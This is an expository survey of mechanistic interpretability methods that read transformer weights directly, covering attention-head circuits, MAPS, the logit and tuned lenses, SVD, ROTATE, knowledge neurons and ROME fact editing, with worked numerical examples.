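Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with attention heads but no feed-forward layers. When such a model has only one layer, its attention can be translated into tokens almost exactly, because each head receives only token embeddings (and information about position) and its output goes straight to the unembedding. Leaving normalisation aside, two tables describe each head. The QK circuit, E·W_QK·Eᵀ, determines which earlier tokens a token attends to. The OV circuit, E·W_VO·U, determines how attending to them changes the next-token scores.

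Together the tables show patterns of three tokens. When "Israel" appears earlier in the text and "K" is the current token, one head raises the score of "nes", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. Many of the patterns are copying, in which a token that has appeared once becomes more likely to appear again where it would fit. Elhage and colleagues looked for copying automatically by computing the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores, and a random matrix should have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copy, which agrees with what the researchers saw in the tables. The measure isn't conclusive, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it receives.

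The tables can also expose mistakes that would be hard to explain without looking inside the model. Suppose one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word attended to "keep", so the same head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", phrases that someone testing the model on ordinary prompts would have little reason to try. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type.

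Even in this simplest case, the result is hard to read as an inventory. With about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, where the procedure is no longer mysterious but there is too much content for a person to keep in mind. The entries also can't always be read one at a time, since a head may have a zero for some pair because another head already handles that pair.

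The description is no longer exact in a model with two or more layers. Heads in the second layer read a residual stream that already includes the first layer's output, so a table computed from token embeddings covers only part of what determines their attention.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, nevertheless used the OV table, M = E·W_VO·U, on full-sized models. Their method, MAPS, has two uses. The first is to check whether a head implements a relation chosen in advance. For "country to capital", they list pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo), look up each country's row in M, and count how often the capital is among the row's top tokens, usually the top 10 (25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary). They count the head as implementing the relation if this happens for at least 15% of the pairs, a threshold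 they chose partly by comparing with heads made of random weights.

They did this for 20 relations in six models: GPT-2 xl, Microsoft's Phi-2, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Pythia, a family of open research models. To check the results, they ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and examined each head's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the scores from the weights and the scores from the runs was 0.85 for matching a country to its capital and 0.95 for copying names. It was lower for some facts, at 0.44 for linking a work to a location and 0.46 for linking a company to a product. For a word's last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could also attend to the rest of the prompt.

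Removing heads gave clearer results. The table shows Pythia 12B's accuracy on three tasks after Elhelo and Geva switched off up to 150 heads that MAPS ranked highest for the relation, and after they switched off the same number of random heads instead.

| Task | Intact model | Without MAPS heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
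| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 |

Removing the country-to-capital heads barely changed accuracy on other tasks (0.89 before, 0.90 after), so these heads were not just generally important. The effects in Llama were often smaller. So for relations that people can write down as pairs of tokens, the weights identify heads that matter. MAPS also recovered all the heads, such as those that copy names, that earlier researchers had found by running GPT-2 small and medium on particular tasks. It flagged another 25 previously unreported heads with similar mappings in the small model and 46 in the medium one. These may do the same job on related tasks, or they may do very little, since a high score in M doesn't show that the head ever attends to the right word.

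This first use can only find relations that someone thought to list. The second starts from the head. It measures how much the head's matrix stretches each token's embedding, ‖e_t·W_VO‖ / ‖e_t‖, and takes the 30 tokens with the highest ratio. For each of these, it takes the five tokens with the highest scores in M. OpenAI's GPT-4o then describes the pattern in the list, or replies that there is none.

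Elhelo and Geva ran this on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of them. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, and between 20% and 60% in the early and last layers. Some heads map a unit of time to a larger one ("day" to "month", "month" to "year"), some capitalise words, and some complete fragments ("inhib" to "inhibition"). People checked a sample and found that GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether a head had a pattern.

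So 62% of heads show some visible pattern, which is a much weaker result than explaining 62% of what the heads do. Each label is based on 150 of roughly 2.5 billion entries, and the choice of entries makes a big difference. Dar and colleagues instead took the highest scores anywhere in M, but this favours tokens with long embeddings. In GPT-2 xl, the sets chosen by the two methods overlapped by only 1% on average. Heads can also have several functions. Of the GPT-2 xl heads that implemented any of the 20 relations, 38% covered more than one of the four categories (knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms).

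MAPS also leaves out W_QK. It can show that a head would turn "France" into "Paris", but not when the head would attend to "France". M has rows only for single tokens, but the scores for most relations predicted the heads' output about as well when the name in the prompt was several tokens long.

### Do all layers use the output vocabulary?

The one solid justification for using vU to interpret a value in a middle layer is that it correctly describes the neuron's *direct* effect on the output, apart from normalisation, because the final vector is the sum of everything the layers add. But every later layer can also use the value, and in the second layer of a large model the direct effect may be the smallest part of the neuron's influence. Interpreting early layers through U assumes that their outputs are already in the representation that the output matrix decodes.

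The logit lens makes the same assumption about the stream, so its results can help test that assumption. According to Belrose and colleagues, the lens fails on several models. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open copy of OpenAI's GPT-3 design, it produced no sensible predictions before layer 21 on the text they show. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, two other open models, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. Across most layers of GPT-Neo, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the lens's failure on early layers as well established. It also notes that the top tokens there mostly come from outside the thousand most frequent, probably because most of the vocabulary is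 outside that thousand.

Belrose and colleagues give two explanations, and only one of them is a problem for reading weights. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so that deleting them leaves a constant missing. They also found that the stream's statistics drift apart as the distance between layers grows, so the same direction may represent different things at different depths. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

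TunedLens(h) = LayerNorm(hA + b)·U

The constant *b* makes up for the missing average, and the matrix A translates the layer's directions into those of the final layer. If a neuron adds s·v to *h*, it adds s·vA inside the bracket, whatever the value of *b*. So a missing constant can ruin the logit lens without affecting the projection of a weight vector, whereas the drift affects both. Reading vAU instead of vU could correct for the drift, but each A is trained on about 65 million tokens of text, so the reading would no longer be data-free. The drift seems to be gradual, since a correction learned for one layer usually works nearly as well on its neighbours. This suggests that vU gets steadily worse towards the bottom of the model rather than failing at a particular layer. A gradual decline also fits the low share of early heads that GPT-4o could label and the lack of agreement between keys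 and values in the lower layers of the Wikipedia model.

The translation also depends on whether a model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding (tied) or two (untied). GPT-2, BERT, Google's Gemma and the smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family tie them. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models use separate matrices. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares the two matrices of OLMo-1B, an untied model. The average cosine between a token's input and output vectors was 0.012, so the two are nearly perpendicular on average. Even after applying the best linear map from one matrix to the other, the average cosine was only 0.574.

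That is expected, because Elhage and colleagues explain that the direct route from embedding to unembedding should predict the *next* token, so "Barack" ought to point towards "Obama" rather than itself. But the same key therefore gives two quite different lists when read with E and with U. For a key in the first layer, E is clearly the right choice. The choice is less clear in the upper layers of an untied model, because the stream has moved towards U by then. This is why Avrahamy and colleagues use U to read their gate vectors in layers 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B.

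A tied model uses the same matrix for input and output, so there is no choice to make, and Avrahamy and colleagues consider the projection valid even in layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B because that model is tied. Findings by Lopardo and colleagues weaken this argument for early layers. They compared the matrix of a tied OLMo with those of an untied one and found that it resembled the output matrix (0.719 after a linear map) more than the input matrix (0.525). Early in training, the shared matrix receives much larger gradients from the output end of the model, so token prediction shapes it more than token representation does. Yet the tied model's early layers were further from the output vocabulary than the untied model's. With a tuned lens trained for each model, the remaining gap to the final prediction at the input layer was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. The two models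 were trained on different versions of the same data set, so tying may not account for the whole difference, but two other pairs of models showed the same pattern.

Normalisation is a smaller problem and easier to fix. Dividing a vector by its size changes only its length, but layer normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which can change the ranking. In the four-token model, factors of 1 and 3 would turn the vector (2, 1) into (2, 3). The scores would become 7, 8, −4 and −5, so "Friday" would rank above "Monday". Because these factors are weights, anyone can multiply them into U beforehand without any data. Dar and colleagues leave normalisation out on the grounds that it changes only a vector's length and not its direction, and they report that their projections of GPT-2 worked well without multiplying in the factors.

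Other things in the weights don't correspond to any token. Elhelo and Geva mention idioms and anything to do with position, such as a head that always attends to the previous word. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models, token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass other information to one another. If the four-token model had a third coordinate with only zeros in U, a neuron that wrote (0, 0, 1) would get the scores (0, 0, 0, 0), even if a later layer depended on its output. In a real model the scores would be small but not exactly zero, so there would still be 30 top-scoring tokens, and a reader might well find a pattern in them.

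A list of tokens can also be misleading about what a neuron does. Some neurons have a value that points almost exactly opposite to their key, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neurons erase information from the stream to make room for more. Projecting such a value onto the vocabulary might make the neuron appear to suppress the names of metals, for example. A more accurate description would be that it deletes a record that metals came up, after the layers that needed the record have used it.

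As a baseline, Avrahamy and colleagues tried simply reading down the list of tokens for gate vectors in Gemma 2 2B, using layers they had chosen because the projection should work there. They took the top tokens of wU as one concept, masked them, took the next ones as another concept, and so on. For each concept, a language model wrote 40 short texts that fitted it and 40 that didn't, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was more active on the first set. The concepts did no better than chance, and some did worse. Many neurons mix several concepts, and the top tokens of a mixed vector may be weakly related to each concept, with the clearest examples of any single concept further down.

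## Separating concepts mixed in one weight vector

Suppose a neuron's value is the sum of two directions, one for riding and one for school. "Saddle" scores 5 on the riding direction and −1 on the school direction, "pupil" scores −1 and 5, and "bus" scores 3 on both. Because projection is linear, their scores on the neuron's value are 4, 4 and 6. "Bus" ranks first although it is the best example of neither concept. With a dozen concepts in the vector, a token may rank first without being related to any of them, because its small scores add up.

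Arithmetic alone can't recover the concepts mixed in a weight vector, because infinitely many pairs of vectors have the same sum, just as 6 could be 3 + 3 or 7 + (−1). Any method that splits weights into concepts therefore has to assume something about what a single concept looks like. Singular value decomposition assumes that the parts are at right angles to one another, while ROTATE (Avrahamy et al.) assumes that each part strongly affects only a few tokens.

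### Singular directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂, … have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of v₁, v₂, …. The singular values σ are ordered from largest to smallest. For an attention head's matrix W_VO, the head reads the direction u from the residual stream and writes the direction v, and σ is the strength of the link, as *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) explains for the image-and-text model CLIP. If x·u₁ is 2 and σ₁ is 3, the head writes 6v₁ (scaled by how much it attends to that position). Multiplying v₁ by the unembedding matrix gives a list of tokens, and the whole calculation uses no input data.

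In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, did this for GPT-2 medium. In one head in layer 22, separate directions corresponded to words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another, a single direction had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. Random matrices gave no such groups. The two researchers also read the word lists for the top 40 directions of each layer's key matrix, 960 lists in all, which took about six hours. They could interpret a larger share of directions in later layers, where they estimated it at roughly 70–80% of the top 50. When OpenAI's GPT-3 labelled directions in three sizes of GPT-2, it found a theme in 40–50% of them in early layers and 80–90% in late ones. But GPT-3 tended to assign themes to meaningless lists, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly corrected this.

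Removing a direction from a matrix means subtracting its piece, σuvᵀ. When Millidge and Black removed the fire direction, the model became less likely to complete a suitable prompt with "fire", and removing other directions had less effect. A single edit rarely changed the model's overall behavior. They had no success with the matrices that determine attention.

More recently, Xue and Andrzejak's *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* also proposes singular directions as units, for feed-forward layers, as an alternative to SAEs that needs no training. In these layers, however, the directions a layer reads don't pair up with the directions it writes, because the keys and values are two matrices with a non-linear function applied to each neuron in between.

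The larger problem is that SVD's directions must be perpendicular to each other, even when the concepts' vectors are not. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose value vectors, *a* and *b*, represent different concepts, each with length 1 and with a cosine of 0.1 between them. The singular directions of this value matrix are *a* + *b*, which promotes both concepts, and *a* − *b*, which promotes one and suppresses the other. A direction with fire at one end and ice at the other could arise in this way from two overlapping concepts that the model stores separately. SVD does better when the vectors differ in length. If *a* is twice as long as *b*, the first singular direction is within 2 degrees of *a*, but the second is about 8 degrees from *b* because it has to be perpendicular to the first.

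SVD also can't return more directions than the matrix has dimensions, so it can't give each feature its own direction in superposition, where a network stores more features than dimensions. In the toy network with five features evenly spaced in two dimensions, SVD returns two directions. Their singular values are equal, so any other perpendicular pair would be equally valid. In real matrices, nearly equal singular values cause a milder form of this problem, because a small change in the weights can rotate their directions into one another.

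Reading only the directions with the largest singular values also leaves things out. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of trained transformers with those expected of a matrix that contains no information. Both the largest and the smallest values depart from that expectation, and their directions overlap considerably with the main directions of the model's activations. A small singular value is therefore not a safe reason to leave a direction off an inventory.

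SVD cannot separate the concepts mixed in a single polysemantic neuron's weight vector, because a single vector is a one-row matrix whose only singular direction is the direction of the vector itself.

### Kurtosis as a sign of a single concept

ROTATE starts from the shape of a vector's token scores. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values:

Kurt(z) = average of ((z − μ)/s)⁴ − 3

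Here μ is the mean of the scores and s their standard deviation. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis zero for a normal distribution, which is roughly what projecting a random vector produces. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a vector that gives ten tokens a score of 1 and all others 0 has a kurtosis of 95. If two such groups of ten tokens score 1, the kurtosis is 45, and with four groups it is 20. Mixing concepts therefore lowers kurtosis, and a method that searches for high kurtosis might separate them.

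The evidence that this works in real models is correlational. Earlier researchers had found neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each promote one concept, and removing one makes the model worse at producing knowledge about that concept. Avrahamy and colleagues compared these with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama and 95% in OLMo. But the concept neurons also have unusually clear vocabulary projections, so some of that difference is expected. High kurtosis comes from training. In a newer OLMo model, kurtosis was near zero before training, rose sharply early on, and ended up highest in the middle and final layers.

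Kurtosis doesn't depend on which tokens have the high scores. Ten unrelated tokens give the same kurtosis of 95 as ten words for horses, and a broad concept with 200 relevant words has lower kurtosis than a mixture of two narrow ones. Tokens that the model hardly saw in training can also have extreme scores that don't reflect any concept, and ROTATE has to exclude a list of known tokens of this kind from the start. *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B*, an informal analysis, leaves open whether neurons close to a token's embedding tend to have a single meaning.

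### How ROTATE splits a vector

Given a weight vector *w*, ROTATE looks for a vector *c* of the same length, called a vocabulary channel, that minimises

L = −λ·log(1 + Kurt(cU)) + 1 − cos(c, w)

The first term rewards high kurtosis and the rest penalises moving away from *w*. Without the penalty, the search could end at whichever direction in the vocabulary has the highest kurtosis, regardless of the neuron. The constant λ sets the balance between the two, and the researchers tried values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

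In the 1,000-token vocabulary, let *w* be an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, *a* and *b*, each favouring its own ten tokens. With λ = 0.3, the loss comes out as follows:

| Candidate for c | Kurtosis | Cosine with w | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| w itself | 45 | 1.00 | −1.15 |
| Halfway between w and a | 70 | 0.92 | −1.20 |
| a alone | 95 | 0.71 | −1.08 |

The halfway vector has the lowest loss of the three, so a channel lies between the mixed vector and a pure concept. Because *a* and *b* are equally good here, the random starting point determines which one the search moves towards.

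To keep the length of the vector fixed, ROTATE obtains *c* by multiplying *w* by a Householder matrix:

R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖²

This matrix reflects a vector in the mirror perpendicular to *h*. With *h* = (1, −1), for example, it swaps the two coordinates and turns (2, 1) into (1, 2). The search takes up to 3,000 small steps and adjusts only the *d* numbers in *h*, rather than the *d*² numbers of an unrestricted matrix. A single reflection is not a rotation, but combining two reflections into a true rotation gave practically identical results.

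Repeating the search would mostly find the same channel again, so ROTATE first masks the tokens responsible for it. If a token's score is more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, it counts as zero in all later rounds. For the halfway vector above, the scores of the ten tokens of *a* are about 9 standard deviations from the mean, and those of the ten tokens of *b* are 3.7. With a threshold of 4, the lowest the researchers tried, ROTATE would mask only the tokens of *a*, and only those of *b* could add to the kurtosis in the next round.

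In a test on Gemma, 20 rounds with masking accounted for 78% of the original vector's length, compared with 19% without masking. The more usual approach, subtracting each channel from *w* before the next round, also did worse than masking. The main experiments used 50 rounds for every vector.

In one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma, the gate and key vectors each have channels for two themes, "until" and "negative". The neuron's activation is +2.76 on a line of code full of minus signs and comparisons, and −4.53 on "it wasn't until 1817 that the city". Its value vector has a channel for "negative" and "positive", which the neuron promotes when its activation is positive. Other channels of the value vector have "wasn't", "until" and "wait" at their suppressed end, so a negative activation promotes these tokens. A single token list for the value vector would mix all of these. ROTATE found the channels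 from the weights, but identifying which ones were active in the two passages required running the model.

### Do the channels match what neurons do?

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. For comparison, they took the 15 SAE features most closely aligned with each gate vector.

Faithfulness is the share of channels for which the neuron is significantly more active on generated texts that fit the channel's description than on generated texts that don't. To measure completeness, the researchers took passages that strongly activate a neuron and found the channel that best matched the residual stream in each. Another language model then had to pick that channel's description from a set of five, where the other four came from different neurons. The SAE rows in the table show results for the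 better of two ways of describing the features.

| | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, SAE features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, SAE features | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
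| Completeness, chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE scores best in every comparison, but in Gemma more than half of its channels fail the faithfulness test. At the 5% significance level used here, about 5% of the unrelated descriptions in the random baseline should have passed, but between 17% and 25% did. Something other than the concept, perhaps a difference in style between the two sets of texts, probably helps descriptions pass.

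The completeness comparison slightly favours ROTATE because its best match comes from 50 channels, while the SAE's comes from 15 features. The term "completeness" also overstates the coverage, because the passages come only from each neuron's 1,000 strongest activations among 2 million tokens, the top 0.05%.

The researchers then removed single channels from gate vectors. Taking *c* to have length 1, the edited vector is

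w′ = w − (w·c)c

Removing a channel reduced the neuron's activation to nearly zero on passages that best matched that channel. Removing a different channel left the activation close to its original level. This is partly because each passage was assigned to the channel c with the largest x·c, and removing c lowers the gate's input by (w·c)(x·c). But the sorting doesn't guarantee that the activation would drop to nearly zero, or that removing other channels would have so little effect.

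The test for values used a prompt in which the model repeats words. A scaled-up value vector took the place of the next word, and the measure was how often the model's output contained the channel's top 50 tokens. Removing the channel cut that frequency by 87–90%. Removing another channel of the same neuron raised it by 14–24% on average, though with very wide variation. The test shows which words the model produces when it treats the value as a word to repeat, which is not the neuron's normal role.

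Finally, they had a language model combine the channel descriptions of 150 Llama neurons into summaries of at most 50 words. A second language model compared these with published descriptions, which Choi and colleagues had generated in 2024 from the texts that activate each neuron most. On passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE's summary won 63–69% of the comparisons. The margins were smaller on the passages that activated the neurons most, where ROTATE was almost level with another baseline, which combined the 20 most activating passages with the tokens from the neuron's raw projection.

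The judge was told to choose a description if at least one of its themes explained the passage, and not to penalise the other themes. This favours long lists, because the comparison penalises omissions but not false entries. In one case, the passage is about the dining room on a cruise ship, and the neuron fires on "the". The winning summary's themes include the word "the", workplace interactions, code overrides, resilience, logins, cardinal directions and possibly female names. In another case, where the passage is about prose poems, the short published description, "references to poetic forms, styles, or innovation", beat a ROTATE summary about code, numerical identifiers and word fragments.

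### Does the method find concepts or impose them?

Channels do more than reorder the top of the neuron's own token list. For 20 Gemma neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues looked up where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the raw projection wU. Of these tokens, 97.1% were outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000.

That result raises the opposite suspicion, that the search may have moved *w* towards a group of related tokens that has little to do with the neuron. The neuron as a whole neither promotes nor suppresses a token in the middle of the ranking. (Some of the tokens may be near the bottom, where the neuron does suppress them, but we can't tell this from a median.) If the neuron is a sum of many concepts, though, the other concepts could have cancelled the token's score, and ROTATE has recovered it.

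Whether the penalty for leaving *w* prevents this depends on how close the channels stay to *w*. The appendix reports a cosine above 0.9 with *w* for early channels, but several channels can't each be that close. The researchers rebuild *w* by adding up the part of it that lies along each channel. A channel with a cosine of 0.9 would supply 81% of *w*, so two would overshoot it, yet all 50 channels together come close to *w*. The 0.9 more likely describes the vector rebuilt from all the channels found up to that point. The runs without masking, which kept finding about the same direction, suggest a cosine of roughly 0.4 for a single channel. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that constrains a channel only weakly, because a vector with a cosine of 0.42 with *w* can still have a cosine of 0.91 with any direction perpendicular to *w*.

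Running ROTATE on random vectors would help settle the matter, but the researchers report no such run, nor one on an untrained network. Random vectors are the more useful control, provided that the trained unembedding matrix is kept, because that matrix contains groups of related tokens regardless of *w*. If random vectors also gave 50 tidy channels each, a tidy channel would not be evidence of a concept in the neuron. Geva and colleagues ran a control of this kind in 2022, and their annotators found patterns in the token lists of random vectors.

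ROTATE found largely the same channels for 50 neurons from four random starting points, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs. But a random vector also lies slightly closer to some groups of tokens than to others, so the channels ROTATE finds in it might be just as stable.

The faithfulness scores are better evidence that the channels reflect the neuron, because they are well above the random baseline. But the labels were based partly on up to five passages per channel in which the channel was strongly active. Any vector with a cosine of 0.4 with *w* will tend to be active in passages where the neuron is active too, so a description of those passages could pass the test even if the token list were meaningless. Two other weight-based baselines went through the same labelling procedure and did no better than chance, so the passages probably don't fully explain the scores. Measuring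 how much the channels themselves contribute would still require testing random vectors at the same distance from *w*, or labels written from the tokens alone.

Results from early layers point to the same gap. Faithfulness was still 0.50 in layer 4 of Llama, even though the output vocabulary should be a poor guide that early in an untied model. Either the output vocabulary is more useful in early layers than other evidence suggests, or the passages account for part of the score.

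ROTATE cannot capture some of what neurons do. The researchers mention neurons that adjust the model's confidence and neurons that process position, which write in directions almost perpendicular to every token. Such a neuron would still get 50 channels, because kurtosis ignores the overall size of the scores and the experiments ran 50 rounds for every neuron. All of these channels would come from the small part of its weights that overlaps with the vocabulary. A neuron with a single concept would also get 50. Applied to all three weight vectors of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, the method would produce about 69 million channels, with no way to tell which are real.

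How long that would take is unclear. Avrahamy and colleagues give a time of 3.8 hours for a Gemma layer, which has 9,216 neurons. But they also say one round for 5,000 neurons takes about 11 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip, and at that rate 50 rounds for the whole layer should take about 17 hours.

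## Whether a fact has its own place in the weights

A fact such as "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" links a subject, a relation and an answer, so a list of every concept in every neuron would not be a list of facts. A fact can have its own entry in an inventory of the weights only if someone can identify the weights that hold it. Researchers have variously proposed that a handful of neurons hold each fact, that a whole layer acts as one memory for many facts, or that facts overlap across many neurons and several layers.

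### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few feed-forward neurons express each fact. They looked for these neurons in a version of BERT with 12 layers, each containing 3,072 feed-forward neurons. BERT fills in blanks, so they tested the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

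To score a neuron on a prompt, they raised its activation in 20 steps from 0 to its normal value w̄. At each step they measured how steeply the probability P of the right answer was changing:

score = w̄ × (average of ∂P/∂w over the steps)

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" scores each neuron by roughly how much probability the model would lose for the correct answer if someone switched the neuron off. The paper kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum on most wordings of the same fact, which left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. However, it adjusted the required share of wordings until the average fell between two and five, so the average largely reflects the choice of that range.

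Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The first result mostly confirms that the selection worked, because the score used to select the neurons already measures the effect of setting them to zero. Web texts that played no part in the selection provide better evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 on texts chosen only for the subject. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from each neuron's value and adding eight times the new one's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of attempts, and never did when they edited random neurons.

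These neurons clearly matter to their facts, but they can't each be specific to one fact. The data set has 27,738 facts and the model has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. At about four neurons per fact, the average neuron would have to be shared by three facts, and by more in the top layers, where most of the selected neurons are.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which isn't plural but tends to come before plural nouns. Editing such neurons shifted the probabilities, but reversed the model's choice between the right and the wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that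 the neurons hold patterns of word use, while the rest of the network determines which word the model chooses.

The search for a fact's neurons also has to start from a fact that someone already knows and several ways of asking about it, so it can't discover stored facts that no one knew to look for. Researchers still use this approach, and *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends it to models that handle images as well as text.

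### A layer as one memory

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in layers instead of neurons. They ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points. Around that position, feed-forward outputs restored up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts when the model reaches the end of a name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. (Dai and colleagues found their neurons near the top, but they had looked only at the position of the blank, where the model produces its answer.)

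In this account, the unit of storage is the matrix W whose columns are the value vectors of all the neurons in a layer. Let *k* be the list of the neurons' activations at the end of a name. The layer's output is then

v = Wk

Meng and colleagues call *k* a key and *v* a value, but here a key is a pattern across the whole layer rather than one neuron's input weights. Such a memory can hold more facts than it has neurons. In a small example with two neurons and three facts, neuron 1 has the value 5·France + 3·Ecuador, and neuron 2 has the value 4·Ecuador + 5·Peru.

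| Subject | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 | Score for France | Score for Ecuador | Score for Peru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 0 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Quito | 3 | 4 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Lima | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 25 |

The model answers correctly for every subject, although Quito shares one neuron with Paris and the other with Lima. Listing only the top token of each neuron would give France and Peru but miss Ecuador. Silencing neuron 1 would make the model answer "Peru" for Quito, and silencing neuron 2 would make it answer "France". A search for knowledge neurons would therefore identify both as neurons for Quito, even though each is also used for another city.

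The layer in the example can also produce a false entry. Suppose another city that the layer has never learned anything about happens to give the activations 4 and 3. The scores are 20, 24 and 15, so the layer outputs "Ecuador" almost as strongly as it does for Quito. W gives an output for every possible *k*, and nothing in W marks which patterns belong to real subjects.

Meng and colleagues tested their account by inserting facts. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes W so that a chosen *k* produces a new output v_new, while disturbing the outputs for other patterns as little as possible:

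W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v_new − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over the patterns to protect, so it records which activations tend to occur together. To move Quito to France in the example, let v_new be (25, 15, 20). With C computed from the three cities, C⁻¹k is (0.06, 0.08) and Λ is (20, −20, 0). This one edit changes the values of both neurons. The France score rises and the Ecuador score falls by 1.2 each in neuron 1's value, and by 1.6 each in neuron 2's. The layer now outputs "France" for Quito. Paris still gives France, now with a score of 31, and Lima still gives Peru.

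In a real model, finding each of the three quantities needed for the edit requires text or running the model. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia, averaged *k* over short random texts that ended in the subject's name, and searched for an output that made the model give the new answer. On 10,000 test facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this score alone doesn't confirm the theory behind ROME. Later editing methods use the same equation. In *SUIT* (2025), for example, *k* represents the subject and *v* the relation and the answer.

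### What a successful edit reveals

If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layer that stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well a ROME edit in that layer worked.

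In layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The findings were the same with other editing methods, success measures and models. Tracing results were related to edit success when the editing task more closely resembled causal tracing, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

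Edits worked in nearly every layer, with an average success score of 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. These high scores left little variation within a layer for tracing to predict, which may be one reason for the weak correlation. They also make a successful edit poor evidence of where a fact is stored. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so if layer 17 adds 3 to the score of "Seattle", an edit in layer 6 that adds 10 to the score of "Paris" will outweigh this without changing the weights that favour "Seattle".

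An edit can even store an association in its own neuron. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) took the feed-forward neuron with the smallest activation on a corpus and wrote into it a link between two randomly chosen common tokens. Where the first token occurred, the second rose from rank 578 to rank 1 among the model's predictions. Elsewhere its rank barely changed, and the model's loss on new text grew by a quarter of a percent. A transformer can therefore use a fact stored in one place, but the experiment doesn't show whether training stores facts that way.

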